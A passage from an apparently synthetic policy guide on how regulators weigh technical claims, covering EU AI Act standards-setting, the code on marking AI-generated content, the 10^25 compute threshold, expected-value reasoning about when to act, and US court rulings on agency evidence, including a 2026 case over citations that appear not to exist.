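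If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can decline to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it get no presumption of compliance. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. A regulator that finds that a cited standard relies on a wrong number should tell its government, which can file an objection.

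### Delay and a shorter procedure

The standards were due in August 2025, but by April of that year CEN and CENELEC expected them in 2026, according to Euronews (2025). Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to complex work, limited resources, a tight timetable and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large and varied committee.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. Drafts approved in the enquiry vote would skip the final formal vote, and the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version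 of the standard.

If a university shows during the enquiry that the specified test cannot measure a required error rate, but the national bodies vote in favour anyway, the standard could be published with the fault, and companies could rely on the faulty clause until it is revised. According to the law firm CMS, committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The Commission would also still review each standard before citing it. But an open enquiry protects against errors only if someone corrects them before publication. The boards could have kept most of the time savings by making an exception for comments with evidence that a requirement is wrong or untestable.

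The shorter procedure was meant to get the standards out by the end of 2026, close to August, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that lawmakers have since moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Companies need time to adapt to a standard before the rules apply, so the committee can't use all of the extra months, but it could use some of them to resolve enquiry comments before it publishes the remaining drafts.

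The first result came on 19 October 2026, when the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management for high-risk AI, and its public enquiry was about to begin a year earlier. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. That doesn't establish that any particular product is accurate, so a regulator should still ask for the product's error rates.

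### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission responded by citing a survey that JTC 21 began in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

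The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. The membership may have changed, the survey's results depended on who answered, and a consultant with corporate clients might count as independent. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics.

A count of seats is also an imperfect measure of influence. National bodies cast the formal votes, so individual experts influence standards mainly through drafting, which favours those whose employers pay them to attend every meeting. But an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European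 Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but that money has to cover their work on standards in every field.

The Commission argues that the committee needs companies because the work requires technical knowledge and they will be the main users of the standards. Under the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission rejected applying those rules to the committee because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

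This is a good argument for giving companies seats, but a firm that knows how its detector fails has a reason to hide this, or to prefer a vague clause that its product can meet. The committee should therefore ask firms for their test results as well as their opinions. The argument also doesn't justify hiding who employs the experts, since the committee could publish affiliations without excluding anyone. The EU's scientific panel already publishes its members' declarations of interest.

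Secrecy also makes vetting harder. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes the complainant's concern that the public can't see JTC 21's agendas or minutes. An outsider who reads a number in the final standard may have no way to find out whether anyone questioned it. The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, so the court ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards doesn't cover them.

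The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. Publishing each standard's table of comments and outcomes, with names removed if necessary, would do the most to help people check the standard's technical claims.

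### The code for marking AI-generated content

The European Commission used a faster process to help companies follow Article 50, the AI Act's rule on marking AI-generated content. Independent experts chaired working groups and wrote a voluntary code of practice, taking about six months from first draft to final text. Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* (2026) reports that the chairs took written feedback on the first draft from hundreds of participants and observers, including companies, academics and civil society groups. They invited comments on the second draft until 30 March 2026, and the Commission published the final code on 10 June.

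The chairs became more cautious about some techniques during drafting. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, the first draft encouraged "forensic" detectors, which look for signs of AI in the content itself and so can work after someone has removed a watermark. The chairs made these detectors optional in the final text, explaining that they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements.

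The chairs also reduced the role of logging and of fingerprinting, which compares content with a record of what a system has produced. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act's draft Code of Practice on marking and labelling* notes that the second draft treated both as supplementary measures instead of a baseline for everyone. The final code makes both optional, and neither is enough on its own.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, accept that one marking technique is usually not enough. Companies that sign the code must normally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no marking. The code acknowledges that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable, and it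 lets companies restrict detectors for these watermarks to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and the police.

The code handles weak technology better than a clause with an untested accuracy figure would, because it identifies the unreliable methods and limits who sees results that could mislead people. But the chairs don't give evidence for some of these judgements. They cite unnamed "scientific reports" for the need to combine techniques, and they cite no test in the passage on forensic detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*'s results on real-world fakes would have supported that passage, and a reference would have let readers judge when newer detectors had become good enough.

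The code is also weak on how companies prove that their marks work. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a company may rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review. Like a regulator reading a vendor's brochure, the authorities will have to judge a claim using evidence from the company making it, so they should ask for the raw results and for tests in which someone tried to remove or forge the mark.

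The code also makes independent tests much easier. Companies must provide a way to detect their marks, and regulators and independent researchers get free access with no limit on the number of requests. A university could run 30,000 genuine photographs through a company's detector. If it flagged none, the false positive rate for that kind of photograph would probably be below 0.01%. To measure recall, the university could generate images with the company's system, edit them as ordinary users do, and count how many the detector still flags.

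Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies can also use other techniques if they can prove to the authorities that these work at least as well.

### NIST's early drafts

NIST often publishes its work at an earlier stage. For its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, it published a concept paper in December 2021 and two drafts in 2022 before the final version in January 2023. Anyone could comment without joining a committee, and NIST posted the comments online.

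In 2025 NIST extended this approach to standards that other organisations will write. In a pilot project on "zero drafts", it collects public views on a subject, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. One of the first subjects was how to test and evaluate AI systems, and NIST published an outline for comment that July, before writing a full draft.

Early publication lets a statistician or a teacher point out a missing base rate before anyone has spent two years of meetings defending the clause. It also leaves a public record of the objection that people can compare with the final standard. But a standards body can rewrite a zero draft in private, so a test requirement that the public asked for may disappear. NIST can also ignore a good objection, as it did for years with the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST could publish the supporting test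 for each number alongside the zero draft. The committee that inherits the draft would then have to decide openly whether to keep the number.

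## Writing a decision that shows how the evidence was weighed

The final decision should show which technical claims affected it and how far the body believed each one. Its reader may be a judge reviewing the rule or an official revising it three years later. Staff can write most of this account by turning each entry in the register of claims that affected the decision into a short record.

### What to record for each claim

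Suppose a consumer group tells a financial regulator that criminals can use AI copies of customers' voices to get past banks' voice checks on the phone. The regulator is considering a rule that would stop banks from relying on voice alone. Its record of the claim could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as restated | A copied voice passes the voice checks at the country's largest banks in at least one attempt in ten |
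| Source | The consumer group, citing a journalist who made 12 calls to one bank in March and got through on 3 |
| What staff checked | They listened to the recordings and confirmed the count. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 57% |
| What nobody has checked | Any other bank, or the new software that this bank installed in June |
| Confidence | About 30% that the claim is true today |
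| What would change the decision | An independent test at four large banks, using current software |

Staff should keep the submitter's own words next to the restated claim. The wording around the British government's deepfake figure changed from "projected" to "were shared" over three publications, and a record of the original would have made the change easy to spot. Staff should state their confidence as a number, because readers disagree about what "likely" means. They should also say what nobody has checked, even though officials may want to leave it out because it makes the rule look weaker. An opponent will probably find the gap anyway, and the decision is easier to defend if the regulator has already explained why it acted despite the gap.

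### Choices between accepting and rejecting

A regulator that is only 30% sure of a claim can still adopt a rule based on it and set a review date, which makes sense if delay could be harmful and the rule is easy to reverse. Someone has to collect data in the meantime, or the regulator will know no more at the review than it did at the start. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials to decide, but the rule may lapse by accident, as the EU's temporary exception for message scanning did for almost four months in 2026.

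The regulator can also place the burden of proof on the submitter, as the FTC did when it barred Workado from making claims about its detectors without reliable evidence. This is more reasonable for vendors than for charities or whistleblowers, who may be unable to pay for a test. In the voice example, it would be fairer to make the banks show that their checks work, since they have the software and the call records.

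A third choice is to adopt a provisional threshold, a number the body openly says it expects to replace. The body should also state what the number is meant to achieve, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether it has stopped working.

Finally, the body can gather data first, as NTIA did with open-weight models in 2024, as long as it names who will measure what and by when.

### When to act and when to test first

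Staff can apply the earlier method for weighing mistakes in monetary terms. They multiply the harm the rule would avoid if the claim is true by the probability that it is true, then compare the result with the cost of the rule if the claim is false, multiplied by the probability that it is false. If the rule costs the same whether or not the claim is true, staff should subtract that cost from the harm avoided before multiplying.

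In the voice example, suppose the rule would cost £10 million over five years and would prevent £50 million of fraud if the claim is true. By acting, the regulator would gain £40 million if the claim is true and lose £10 million if it is false. At 30% confidence, the expected gain is (0.3 × £40 million) − (0.7 × £10 million) = £5 million, so the regulator should act. It would break even at 20% confidence.

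The table shows how the answer moves when the estimates change.

| Probability that the claim is true | Fraud prevented if true | Cost of the rule | Break-even probability | Expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £50m | £10m | 20% | £5m |
| 15% | £50m | £10m | 20% | −£2.5m |
| 30% | £25m | £10m | 40% | −£2.5m |
| 30% | £50m | £20m | 40% | −£5m |
| 30% | £100m | £10m | 10% | £20m |

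Halving the fraud estimate weakens the case for the rule as much as halving the probability does. Staff should therefore vet the harm figure as carefully as the technical claim, especially because a submitter can exaggerate the harm while reporting every test honestly.

A test is worth paying for if it could change the decision. A perfect test would save the regulator from adopting a useless rule, which has a 70% chance of happening and would waste £10 million. No test can therefore be worth more than £7 million here. A more realistic test might give the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that the claim is true and the test confirms it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, and the chance that the claim is false but the test wrongly confirms it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. If the regulator adopts the rule only after a confirmation, its expected gain is

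0.27 × 40 − 0.07 × 10 = £10.1 million

That is £5.1 million better than acting without a test. If the test delays the rule by six months out of the five years, the regulator loses a tenth of the £10.1 million, which reduces the test's value to about £4.1 million. Several hundred phone calls to four banks would cost far less.

The regulator could also adopt the rule now and withdraw it if the test does not confirm the claim. On these figures, this is worth another £0.5 million if costs and benefits are spread evenly over the five years. If the banks have to spend the whole £10 million at the start, waiting for the result is better.

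If the regulator started at 90% confidence, the same test would not change its decision. Even a negative result would leave the probability at 50%, well above the break-even point, so the regulator would still adopt the rule.

The calculation is much less helpful for a possible catastrophe. If a £10 million rule might prevent £1 trillion of damage, the break-even probability is one in 100,000, and nobody can reliably distinguish that probability from one in a million. The body should then state in its decision that it relied on a judgement about caution. The law may also limit what the body can consider. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards.

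### The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act sets a provisional threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than that. For a common type of model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

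Lawmakers agreed on the number in December 2023. The Commission justified it by saying that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that nobody yet understood the models above this level well enough. The threshold covered the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated had used about twice that much computation. President Biden's executive order of the same year used 10^26 for its main reporting requirement. Neither number seems to be based on a measurement of how risk rises with computation.

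A practical advantage of the threshold is that it can give earlier notice than any test of capability, because a company can estimate the figure before the model exists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed that companies notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main training run.

Critics object that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of risk. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changing. Developers can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the amount of training computation may reflect little of this. Another study for the research centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposed a way to measure how widely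 people use a model, because faults such as bias can matter more when a model has many users.

The threshold is also out of date, but whether it should go up or down depends on its purpose. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a 10^25 model from 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold. The threshold should therefore come down if it is meant to catch every model as capable as GPT-4 was, but go up if it is meant to catch only the leading models, because many unremarkable models now exceed it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising it.

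The law already allows some flexibility. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it doesn't deserve the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below it, including after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But Article 51 sets no review date and doesn't define "necessary".

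In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is awkward because it is hard to choose a better threshold without first deciding what it should detect. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. No change is known since then. In August, the Commission gained enforcement powers that include restricting a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*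 (2026).

Erben and colleagues proposed regular review periods, which would fix part of the problem. The Commission could also check the threshold as it would check a detector, by testing models just above and just below 10^25 for the capabilities it is concerned about. If the two groups perform about equally well, the threshold no longer separates risky models from others.

### What US courts require

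An American agency that set such a number might have to defend it in court. Judges generally ask whether the agency disclosed its technical basis, answered the important objections and explained how the facts support the rule, rather than whether it chose the best number.

The leading case on disclosure is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The EPA had set limits on dust from new cement plants but released the details of its tests afterwards, too late for manufacturers to comment on them. A federal appeals court in Washington sent the limits back to the agency. In 2008 the same court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had published its staff's studies of radio interference with parts blacked out. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that the disclosure requirement has no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act,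 and the Supreme Court has never directly decided the question. For now, an agency takes a legal risk if it bases a rule on a vendor's test that critics can't see.

Agencies have a firmer duty to answer comments. The Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that they must consider and respond to significant ones. Broadly, a comment is significant if the rule would have to change were the comment correct, which is close to the test staff use to rank claims in the register. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the court voted 5–4 to suspend a plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the majority thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. An agency that uses a language model to sort comments could miss a question like that. According to Lee,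 former officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology.

The standard case on agency reasoning is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it expected many drivers to detach the belts. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, which had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

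An agency can act on imperfect evidence. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision to loosen limits on media ownership, although the FCC had only patchy data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. The FCC had acknowledged the gaps, and the court noted that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. Courts also defer especially to agencies' predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency can therefore act on a claim it considers only 30% likely, if its statute allows this and it explains why. If it later changes its mind, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) requires it to acknowledge the change and give good reasons.

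### The ruling on citations in a health policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. Its notices required programmes to promote "body literacy", which it described as understanding how the body works when healthy. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. The case concerns an agency's duty to have evidence for what it requires, though it isn't about regulating AI.

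On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper ruled that the policy was probably unlawful. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he wrote that the notices cite health studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" they are cited for, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, and the opinion cites no evidence of how the notices were written.

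Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, reported that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. She said two appeared to be invented and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals. Talmor had an interest in the result, but anyone with access to a library could repeat her check. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion* (2026) states that the government did not defend the sources. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that one of the similar articles concerned infections among adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions. It also states that the judge "found" HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist, which is stronger than what he wrote.

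The citations were a small part of the ruling, and the policy would probably have failed even if they had been accurate. Cooper also thought that important terms in the policy were too vague, that HHS had ignored contrary evidence, and that it had not acknowledged how far it was departing from its earlier approach. HHS had conceded a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy.

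At the hearing, the government's lawyer said not all the programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper gave this no weight because the notices said otherwise, and courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. Officials therefore can't count on their lawyers to supply a missing explanation later.

Cooper's preliminary ruling barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final decision but did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Crosscheck found no notice of appeal by 1 September. The dispute continued in October, when Hennepin County alleged that the government had awarded the money illegally and out of public view (Fitzgerald, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*, 2026).

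HHS could have checked seven references in an afternoon, using the steps staff use for a submitter's footnotes. Officials would have learned before publication that the studies they were relying on did not provide evidence that teaching body literacy prevents pregnancy, though correcting the references would not have produced that evidence.
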